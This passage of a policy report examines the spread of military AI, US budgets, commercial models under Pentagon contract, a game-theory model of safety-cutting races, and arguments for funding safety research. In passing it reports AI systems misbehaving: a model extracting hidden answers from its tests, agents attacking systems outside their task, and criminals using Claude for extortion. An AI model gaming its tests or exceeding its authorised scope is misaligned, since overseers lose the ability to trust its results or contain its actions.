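| United Kingdom | Brimstone missile in service | Targeting network in development | Brimstone in Libya, with older radar software |

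The Turkish case is probably the most misreported. In 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2 and similar weapons against retreating fighters a year earlier. It said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu had chosen its own target or killed anybody, though many news outlets reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer says that an operator has to approve each attack.

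Iran's entries are even weaker evidence of autonomous targeting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Ababil-5 and Mohajer-6 as armed surveillance drones, which an operator can fly without target recognition. They also list the THeMIS, an Estonian ground vehicle used in Ukraine. It steers itself, but they say only that it "potentially" handles targeting.

A list of AI weapons can mislead by leaving out older weapons that do much the same job. Britain's Brimstone missile can search an area with its radar and pick out armoured vehicles, but engineers wrote its recognition rules long before the current wave of machine learning, so such a list may omit it. British aircraft fired a salvo of Brimstones at a column in Libya in 2011. Britain's main newer project is a network to connect sensors and weapons. A 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for it, with delivery in 2027.

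The best evidence on cyber operations concerns commercial and open models rather than tools that armies built. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware in emails to officials. The malware used Qwen, an openly available language model from China, to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer to collect files. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to hackers from Russian military intelligence. This was a modest use of AI in war, since an ordinary program could have contained the same commands. The spying campaign that used Claude against about thirty organisations was more ambitious.

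States' cyber programmes are almost impossible to compare using public figures. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wants more than $20 billion for cyberspace capabilities but doesn't say how much of that is for AI.

### Budgets and quantities

The United States publishes the most detailed figures. Most of the large ones are requests that Congress hasn't approved.

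| American funding | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal year 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Drones, defences against drones, and support, 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested |
| AI computing infrastructure, 2027 | $46 billion | Requested |
| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence", 2027 | $2.4 billion | Requested |
| AI "pace setting projects", 2027 | $0.5 billion | Requested |
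| Drones and defences against drones, 2027 | $6.2 billion | In a Senate committee's bill |

Under the requests in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the group's budget would grow about 237-fold, from $225.9 million to $53.6 billion. That increase probably overstates the growth in autonomous weapons. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that the group could take up to five years to spend the money, and that the request combines all the department's unmanned efforts for the first time. Only $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defending against drones, and $4.5 billion to "collaborative autonomy".

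In October 2026, Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion to build autonomous systems in much larger numbers. Most of this money is probably already counted in the $53.6 billion, because Hegseth wants it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority, and the official overview puts the $53.6 billion in the same reconciliation package. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats the two sums as separate.

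Hegseth also spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions later. The Army forecast tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The two statements may cover different services or kinds of drone, and neither is a count of deliveries.

Congress may provide far less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences, less than an eighth of the request. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the plan to rely on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". In mid-November the funding was still unresolved and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

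Worldwide totals are much less reliable. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* estimates that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Yet Bloomberg Government put American military AI research alone at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020. American spending in 2020 could exceed the world's in 2022 only if spending fell in between, so the two estimates almost certainly count different things.

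### Commercial models under military contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, so the Pentagon may have spent less than the combined $800 million.

Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first company to put an advanced model on classified government networks. According to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. By 1 May 2026, after the dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified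 systems. In August it added ChatGPT and Grok to the AI portal where it already offered Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

Removing Claude has been slower than adding its rivals. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The reports they link to on the difficulty of switching date from March, so the switch may have gone better since. Either way, the Pentagon has to test each replacement afresh.

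The new suppliers also set limits on use. OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms seem to allow software that proposes targets to a person, as Claude did inside Maven.

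Smaller states can also license commercial models now. The Belfer Center points out that Google, Meta and OpenAI have lifted their bans on military use. The US government can still interrupt the supply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them 18 days later.

### Armed groups, criminals and private firms

Armed groups have used ordinary drones for about a decade. The Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican drug cartels have since carried out similar attacks. People steered the drones in these attacks, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of an armed group using a drone that finds its own targets.

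That absence is only moderate evidence, because investigators took apart Russian drones in Ukraine but nobody routinely does this with wreckage in Sudan or Myanmar. The Belfer Center warns that open models will let terrorist groups and militias do more damage. This is plausible, especially for planning and writing code, but it is a forecast about capability, not a report of an attack.

Criminals are further ahead in cyber operations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand money. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to steal and how much to demand. The misuse was deliberate, and it shows that an attacker can now do alone what, by Anthropic's account, would once have taken a team.

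Private firms build most of these systems and also keep them running during wars. Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence in the fighting to retake Kherson. The US Army has appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a new reserve unit. A government that relies on a company in this way may not know when the company changes a system.

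### Why the technology spreads, and what slows it

Cheap processors probably matter most for drones. A $300 minicomputer like those in the Russian wreckage would add about a tenth to the price of a $2,900 drone. Armed forces can also buy the camera, motors and radio from civilian suppliers.

Open models make software much cheaper to develop because anyone can download and adapt them. Researchers linked to the Chinese military built ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama, and a team at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Building such models from scratch would be too expensive for most states, particularly with export controls on the best chips.

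Armies also copy weapons that work against them. Russia makes its own version of the Shahed, the Geran-2. The United States developed another version, LUCAS, and first used it against Iran in March 2026, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*. Engineers can copy an airframe from wreckage without learning how its makers tested it. They may also be able to copy unencrypted recognition software.

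A force that copies software still has to retrain it on images of the enemies and terrain it faces, as Maven's team did for Ukraine. An armed group can film a border post fairly easily, but it will struggle to get thousands of pictures of a particular air-defence vehicle.

Even rich armies find it hard to build the hardware and fit it into their forces. Replicator, a 2023 American initiative to field thousands of cheap drones, ran into unreliable hardware and supply-chain bottlenecks, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes slow procurement and "slow and incomplete" learning from current wars.

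Skilled people are also scarce. The Pentagon is only now creating career paths for specialists in autonomous systems, and it doesn't plan to establish its Autonomous Warfare Command until October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Jamming stops many piloted drones, which gives armies a strong reason to want ones that can finish an attack on their own. But both sides in Ukraine also connect drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the drone needs no recognition software and a person stays in control.

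### How spread affects accidents

Suppose three experienced forces each use a weapon 10,000 times a year, and it attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 uses. Together they cause about three wrongful attacks a year. Ten more forces then get copies, test them less, and use them in conditions their makers never considered. If each newcomer uses the weapon 1,000 times a year and it attacks the wrong target once in 500 uses, they add 20 wrongful attacks a year. The newcomers then account for a quarter of all uses but 87 per cent of the wrongful attacks.

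The number of possible encounters between military AI systems grows faster than the number of forces that own them. Three forces form three pairs, while 13 form 78. Most pairs will never meet, but any hostile pair that does could escalate like the two border programs.

When many armies license the same commercial model, they share its faults. Their systems could all misread the same kind of message in the same week, whereas separate programs would probably fail under different conditions. One advantage of a shared model is that the supplier can send the same correction to every customer, though copies made from wreckage or adapted from an open model won't receive it.

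Spread doesn't have to make war more dangerous for civilians overall, since some of the newcomers would otherwise fire unguided rockets.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Competition could also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this might happen in a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. According to the paper, the model can also apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

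The model makes these assumptions:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
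- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, skill decides the race, because abandoning every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

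Take first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1 time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε ÷ n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

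If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With μ at 2 and maximum enmity, if there are two teams, both choose complete safety. If there are five, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the second team limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Winning is therefore worth at most s − d to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than d ÷ e, so the leader sets its safety level at d ÷ e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. With a lead of 0.05 and the same enmity, it chooses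 0.1, and a disaster is 90 per cent likely.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The table applies the formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, no capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
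| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity between them usually make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities also makes it more likely, because a team cuts precautions to compensate when it learns that it is weak, and the leading team does the same when it sees a rival close behind.

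There are exceptions to both results. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk slightly. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat four others. If skill matters less (μ at 1) and enmity is the same, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42 per cent risk, compared with 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

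Military AI differs from this race because no single army "wins" by fielding the first drone that recognises tanks, and every army's weapons can fail, not just the leader's. This makes the risk higher than in the model, since carelessness by armies that are behind can also cause accidents. However, most of these failures are local, while a disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing. Safety also has some military benefit, because a drone that hits the wrong vehicle has missed its target. The model's percentages therefore don't indicate real accident rates. The incentive for a state to accept more risk when a hated rival seems close is the part of the model that applies best to military AI.

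The result about information can be read as an argument for secrecy, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that keeping knowledge of capabilities secret could help in some situations. But they warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need. The model also covers only knowledge of who is ahead. If two armies could show each other how thoroughly they test, each would have less reason to fear that the other was getting ahead by skipping tests.

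### Scharre's case against calling it an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race and that calling this competition a race may itself do harm. He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which two or more rivals, under pressure from each other, increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. Scharre took the $5 billion that the United States was spending on military AI research, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget, as proof that nothing on that scale was happening. He adds that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon.

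The American figures look different now. The $102.5 billion requested for technology and autonomy in 2027 is about 7 per cent of the $1.45 trillion total, which would itself be far more than 10 per cent above the 2026 budget of roughly $1 trillion. But the $102.5 billion includes items such as logistics and defences against drones, so it isn't comparable with Scharre's figure. The lines specifically for AI come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent, and Congress may reject much of it. Wallace's test also requires at least two countries to speed up their military spending at the same time. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, though its real spending is probably higher. Scharre's conclusion may still hold, but it is much less clear-cut than it was in 2021.

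Each state that arms itself makes others feel less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma, and a state that believes it is in a race may field a system before it finishes testing. Militaries already tolerate many accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents caused almost a third of all deaths in the forces. A slow bureaucracy can still move ahead before testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight.

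Scharre's clearest example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that rushing to meet a deadline can lead to deaths, but the deadline came from funding, and no foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft of this kind. It is therefore weak evidence that a perceived race leads developers to cut tests.

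Recent American policy is better evidence. The 2027 budget overview says the department's AI projects will demonstrate the faster pace it needs "to stay ahead of our adversaries", and Hegseth's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Officials are using rivalry to justify speed, as Scharre feared. It is less clear that rivalry has led them to drop particular tests, since Hegseth cited redundancy and cost when he halved the Pentagon's independent test office.

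## The argument for funding safety and security research beforehand

If rivalry pushes armed forces to field AI quickly, they will have little time after deployment to learn how to make it safe. Since 2016, several researchers and former officials have argued that safety and security research should come first. Safety research aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and security research aims to protect them against intrusion, theft and manipulation.

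### Six versions of the argument

In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy challenged safety researchers to find and report specific problems that could lead to a malevolent AI, and to publish solutions before publishing any dangerous source code. They modelled this on computer security, where experts publish attacks as well as defences. They were writing about deliberate malice, not military accidents. They didn't explicitly ask for public money, though they complained that researchers missed out on recognition and funding because they worked under so many labels, such as "machine ethics" and "superintelligence control". In *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, Yampolskiy estimated the same year that only about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers were fully immersed in studying how to deal with failures of multi-skilled systems.

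In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Greg Allen and Taniel Chan recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set up organisations dedicated to AI safety, and that DARPA fund research on fail-safe technology. They wrote the report at Harvard's Belfer Center for the director of IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. They also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, so they saw safety research as part of building AI systems rather than an alternative to it.

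Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, was more pessimistic in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He expected the American military to lose control of some of what it creates, and thought keeping humans in the loop wouldn't help much. Deterrence discourages attacks but doesn't prevent accidents. He recommended that the military plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily, and work with its opponents on shared reporting systems and contingency plans.

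A few months later, after Google staff had protested against Project Maven, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published advice for armed forces. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, Eckersley (2018) advised them to fund research into making machine learning predictable, robust and safe, and to share the results with civilian researchers. He also wanted them to make defensive cybersecurity a major objective and to keep machine learning out of the kill chain for the time being. They could use it for logistics, repairs and network defence instead.

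In 2021, Arnold and Toner argued to American policymakers that the federal government and private industry were investing billions in AI research each year, with almost none of it going to safety. They asked for more research money, a shared record of accidents and near misses, a national testbed where developers could try out their systems, and research alliances with other countries. They suggested that companies might report their accidents more readily if the government kept commercially sensitive details confidential.

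The most recent of the six is from June 2026. In it, Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, ask AI researchers to help lead research on arms control. They don't propose a funding amount, but they suggest three subjects: ways to verify what a military AI system can do, cooperation between adversaries, and the gradual loss of human control.

| | Who should act | Main request | Would it delay deployment? |
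|---|---|---|---|
| Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016 | AI safety researchers | Report dangers and publish solutions first | No |
| Allen and Chan, 2017 | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, DARPA | Safety organisations and fail-safe research | No |
| CNAS, 2018 | American military and intelligence agencies | Plan for accidents and design for recovery | Perhaps a little |
| Eckersley, 2018 | Armed forces in general | Safety research, and no machine learning in the kill chain for now | Yes |
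| Arnold and Toner, 2021 | American government | Research money, accident reports, testing capacity | No |
| Fujimoto and Benz, 2026 | AI researchers | Research on verification and arms control | Only if states agree on limits |

None of them sets out the whole argument formally, but it seems to rest on five premises:

1. Failures of military AI can be grave and hard to reverse.
2. The knowledge needed to prevent them is missing and takes years to gain.
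3. Repairing a system after deployment costs more than building it safely, or comes too late.
4. Armed forces and their suppliers spend too little on safety, because rivals press them and other people bear much of the harm.
5. Public money would produce results that engineers can use.

The claim about repair makes the timing important. Without it, a government could wait to see which accidents happen and then pay for research on those.

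### The size of the harm

Past attacks already provide strong evidence of grave harm. The Vincennes and Minab attacks together killed more than 400 people. But these were failures of whole systems, including people and databases, and neither shows that a learning algorithm caused the deaths.

The worst possibility, an accidental war, hasn't happened, but Fujimoto and Benz describe why one might be hard to stop. Governments usually settle misunderstandings by presenting evidence until both sides accept an explanation. If an AI weapon does something catastrophic, its owner may be unable to explain why or promise that it won't happen again, so the other side has less reason to stand down.

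Danzig admits that nobody can reliably estimate such risks, so it is hard to say how much research is worth funding. Suppose an accidental war would do $1 trillion of damage. If a research programme cuts the chance of one by 1 in 10,000 each year, it is worth $100 million a year. If it cuts the chance by 1 in a million, it is worth $1 million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two cases. The possibility of a catastrophe therefore justifies some spending, but it is not enough to determine the amount, for which more ordinary accidents are a better guide.

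### Missing knowledge and known fixes

One objection is that ignorance isn't the main problem. Armed forces often know how to prevent an accident but fail to, because their buying process is slow or nobody keeps the data up to date. Several of the best-documented cases support this.

| Failure | What might have prevented it | Did anyone know how to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner shot down by the Vincennes, 1988 | A display showing whether an aircraft is climbing | Yes, an engineer had asked for one |
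| Missed Scud at Dhahran, 1991 | Corrected clock software | Yes, specialists had written it |
| Attack on the school at Minab, 2026 | A comparison of old and new satellite images | Yes |
| Target software wrongly sure of itself, 2021 | Reliable estimates of its own uncertainty | Partly |
| AI agents attacking systems outside their task, 2026 | A model that reliably keeps to its limits | No, though outside barriers help |

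Minab is the clearest case for the objection. According to Semafor, an internet search might have prevented the disaster, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The military also had computer-vision software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers normally sent a target to that software only after they had noticed something odd, so it was of little use against an error nobody suspected. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian weapon maker, told Livingstone that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school, not the AI, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

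A laboratory could have doubled its safety research without changing any of the first three cases. Those cases needed better procurement, better data or a commander who insisted on a check. This is a serious weakness in the argument for funding such research, at least as a way to prevent the kinds of accidents that armed forces have already had.

This is less of a weakness for newer systems. The table leans towards known fixes partly because public inquiries take years, so the accidents with good records mostly involve old technology. The last two cases in the table involve machine learning, and in both the engineers lacked a reliable solution. For example, nobody knows how to make a model stay within its authorised scope every time, so even a better procurement office couldn't buy a way to do it. It could still buy a firewall, which is often the better choice for now.

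### Research on systems that don't exist yet

A different objection is that researchers can't make a system safe before they know how it works. In 2016, hardly anyone would have guessed that armed forces would soon use language models to help choose targets. Much of the safety research from that period was about game-playing programs, then the most impressive kind of AI.

Some early safety research turned out to be relevant to later systems. Eckersley described a program that controlled a roadrunner in a video game and learned to kill the roadrunner near the end of the first level, because it could score more points there than on the second. Eight years later, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers from its tests. The two systems have very little in common technically, but both raised their scores in ways their makers didn't want, so researchers who had studied the problem in games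 at least knew what to look for.

Recognising a problem is easier than solving it, and solutions seem to transfer less well. In 2018, a team led by Anish Athalye examined nine new defences against images designed to fool recognition software. The team broke six completely and a seventh partly. Eckersley cited this line of work as a sign that progress would be difficult.

How long a system stays in use also matters. Arnold and Toner point out that airlines, stock exchanges and government agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and that the AI models of 2020 could also be in use for decades. If a weapon stays in service for 20 years and a five-year research project starts when it is introduced, the results can still help for 15 years. But if an army replaces its language model every six months, the same project has to stay relevant through ten generations of models.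 Research on general problems, such as measuring uncertainty or restricting an agent's access, is more likely to stay useful than research specific to one design.

### Repair after deployment

Danzig uses computer networks as evidence that fixing problems late is expensive. Governments and companies came to depend on insecure digital systems, and he thinks regaining control at that stage is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible". Military AI has the same problem because it runs on the same kinds of computer. Eckersley adds that when many weapons share the same code, an enemy who can take over one drone or artillery piece may be able to take over all of them.

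Armed forces are also coming to depend on particular AI systems. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told senior Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", a status that brings stable, long-term funding. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that the decision was due to take effect by the end of September. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Redesigning a system during a war that depends on it is much harder than doing so before the military signs the contract.

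Palantir's response to Minab helps test whether repair is really so expensive. The company had tools for re-checking the intelligence behind a target by September, when Bloomberg published the investigation summarised in Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, so the work took less than seven months. Nobody has published what the tools cost or how well they work.

The Minab case supports only half of the premise. The repair came too late for the people in the school, but it was fairly quick, and there is no sign that it cost more than it would have before the war. It also doesn't seem to have needed years of basic research. Minab is therefore a good argument for building obvious checks before a campaign starts, but a much weaker one for funding long-term science.

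A check like this could be valuable even if it made many mistakes. Suppose 2 targets in a list of 1,000 have badly outdated entries, and a tool flags 90 per cent of outdated entries and 5 per cent of good ones:

- 2 outdated entries × 0.90 = 1.8 correctly flagged
- 998 good entries × 0.05 = 49.9 wrongly flagged
- about 52 flags × half an hour each = 26 hours of work

Nearly all the flags would be false alarms, but one person could check them all in 30 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. The low base rate that makes a list of suspects so dangerous does little harm here, because a false alarm takes up half an hour of an analyst's time and doesn't get anyone killed. The tool would still be useless if staff ignored its warnings, as they reportedly did with earlier alerts about old intelligence.

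Fixing a system late seems most expensive when the flaw is in its basic design or the system is already widely distributed. Palantir could change software that runs on servers and has one main customer. Correcting a flaw would be far harder in 300,000 cheap drones that may already be in storage or at the front, or in an open model that foreign armies have downloaded.

### Who bears the harm

Economists would expect a military to spend too little on safety if other people suffer most of the damage. Suppose a check on targets costs a command $20 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm to the command, in wasted missiles and investigations, and $50 million of harm to civilians. The total benefit is three times what the check costs, but a command that counts only its own losses would not buy it. Putting a price on deaths is crude, but the command's incentive is the same whatever price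 one uses.

Competition makes unintended failures more likely. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* warned that pressure to gain an advantage could lead states to deploy untested and poorly understood systems. Arnold and Toner give the example of Boeing, which developed its 737 MAX under extreme time pressure to compete with an Airbus model. Two crashes killed hundreds of people. The case doesn't involve machine learning, but it shows a company cutting corners even though its own customers were on board. A weapon maker presumably has less reason to be careful if its failures mostly kill foreigners.

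Consequences for the responsible institution can also be slow. Hudson points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after AI-supported strikes cause grave harm to civilians. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab. Because the investigation was still unpublished, other commands and suppliers couldn't learn much from it.

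Armies and their suppliers have some reasons to pay for safety. Armies want accurate weapons for selfish reasons, and suppliers respond to politics. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection as a way to anticipate its challenge in a divided Washington. This suggests that Palantir expects lawmakers to care about civilian protection, though it doesn't show that the company funds safety research. Underinvestment is probably worst in problems that rarely hurt the buyer, such as harm to foreign civilians, escalation with another state, and attacks on third parties' networks.

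The premise also supports giving control of the money to people who have no deadline for fielding a weapon. A science agency or an independent test office fits that description better than the command that wants the system. The usual reason for government funding, that private firms won't pay for something everybody needs, only partly applies here because the Pentagon already runs on public money.

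### What research has produced

Arnold and Toner cite the cryptographic protocols that protect communications and the sensors behind modern airbags as successes of federal research. Both are so widely used that they probably repaid the government's investment many times over. But Arnold and Toner chose these examples with hindsight, and people rarely remember the programmes that produced nothing.

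Research doesn't have to succeed often to be worth funding. A $50 million programme with a one in ten chance of preventing $500 million of harm would be expected to break even. But it is hard to know whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand.

Public money has clearly paid for better measurement, including AISI's tests of how often agents stray and DARPA's free tools for attacking recognition software. A military buyer could use both today. Neither fixes the underlying fault, but knowing how often a model strays might persuade a buyer to choose another or limit what the first can access.

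No method yet lets one state check another's military AI. Fujimoto and Benz propose testing whether computing power is a good indicator of danger in military systems, since inspectors could measure it more easily than a model's intentions. Small models that run on a drone's $300 computer could easily be an exception. Fujimoto and Benz also note that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same laboratories do both civilian and military work. Software is probably even harder to inspect than laboratories.

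Researchers have their own interests, too. Pistono and Yampolskiy list unethical safety researchers among the people who might build a dangerous AI, since doing so would help those researchers justify their funding. A more ordinary worry is that researchers who depend on grants have a reason to exaggerate the danger, just as contractors have a reason to play it down. Funders can reduce this problem by paying for results that others can reproduce, for example on a shared testbed of the kind Arnold and Toner suggest.

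Another question is whether to publish the research. Eckersley wants militaries to share safety research with civilians. Danzig's argument also supports sharing it with rivals, because an accident with a rival's AI system or computer virus may harm the United States too. States that acquire these technologies later may also have lower safety standards and less money to meet them. But better recognition software would make an enemy's missiles more accurate. Methods for stopping a runaway agent or recording its actions seem much safer to share than methods for telling a real tank from a decoy.

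### Delay, and the opposite worry

The most common objection is that safety work takes time that an armed force may not have. Feinberg wrote in his letter that it was "imperative that we invest now" in integrating AI across the military. If a rival fields a decisive weapon first, a more cautious force could lose a war. Soldiers can die because of even a short delay, as they did at Dhahran.

This objection has little force against most of the six proposals, because paying for research doesn't require anyone to stop deploying military AI. An agency can give a university $20 million while the army continues to use Maven. The objection does apply to Eckersley's proposal to keep machine learning out of target selection until researchers had solved problems that remain unsolved eight years later. An army that had followed his advice would have given up whatever advantage Maven provides.

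How much it would have given up is unclear. American planners value the speed, and it may have saved soldiers' lives. Shabibi found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. Today's software may still do so, but anyone who says that delay leads to more civilian deaths should be able to show that deployment prevents them.

Some critics of arms control are also concerned about the kind of research that Fujimoto and Benz want. They argue that the openness needed for inspections would reveal weaknesses to an adversary, or that an agreement could make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Fujimoto and Benz reply to both objections by saying that states will have to compromise. That doesn't answer the objection about openness, but research on verification could help, because it looks for ways to check compliance that reveal as little as possible.

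Others worry that safety research will speed up deployment. Commanders who would keep an unreliable drone in storage may send a more reliable one into a city. Allen and Chan would probably have regarded this as a success, and in some cases it would be. But more reliable weapons can lead to more strikes, and so to more deaths in total.

This is a reason to be selective about research rather than avoid it. A better estimate of a weapon's failure rate can lead to more or less use, depending on the result. Work on shutting systems down, keeping records and preventing escalation reduces harm without making an attack much more tempting.

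### What governments and donors spend

No government seems to publish a total for its spending on AI safety and security research, and people disagree about what should count. The public figures come mostly from announcements of particular programmes. The table lists six from 2023 to 2025, along with two figures for military AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large charitable funder, and ARIA is a British agency that funds high-risk research.

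| Funding | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation with Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $20 million | Grants for research on safe learning systems |
| British taskforce that became AISI, 2023 | £100 million | Initial budget, including tests of advanced models |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 | £59 million | Research on mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Canada's AI safety institute, 2024 | C$50 million | Five years of funding |
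| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Planned grants for technical safety research |
| Alignment Project, led by AISI, 2025 | £15 million | Research grants from governments, companies and donors |
| Palantir's Maven contract, 2025 | $1.3 billion | The most the Pentagon could pay under one contract |
| Pentagon budget lines specifically for AI, 2027 | $48.9 billion | A request, of which $46 billion is for computing infrastructure |

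The six research sums total roughly $320 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's request for AI in 2027 and about a quarter of the ceiling on the Maven contract, which the Pentagon has raised from its 2024 level of $480 million.

The comparison is rough and could understate or overstate the gap. The research sums cover several years, while the request covers one, so the real gap is wider. Some money may also have been counted twice, because the funders support each other's programmes. But the list leaves out other public and charitable grants, anything announced since 2025, and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which may well exceed everything on the list. The request also includes computing infrastructure, which isn't a weapon, and the Pentagon could use some of it for testing. Without it, the 2027 request falls to $2.9 billion, and the research sums come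 to about 11 per cent of that.

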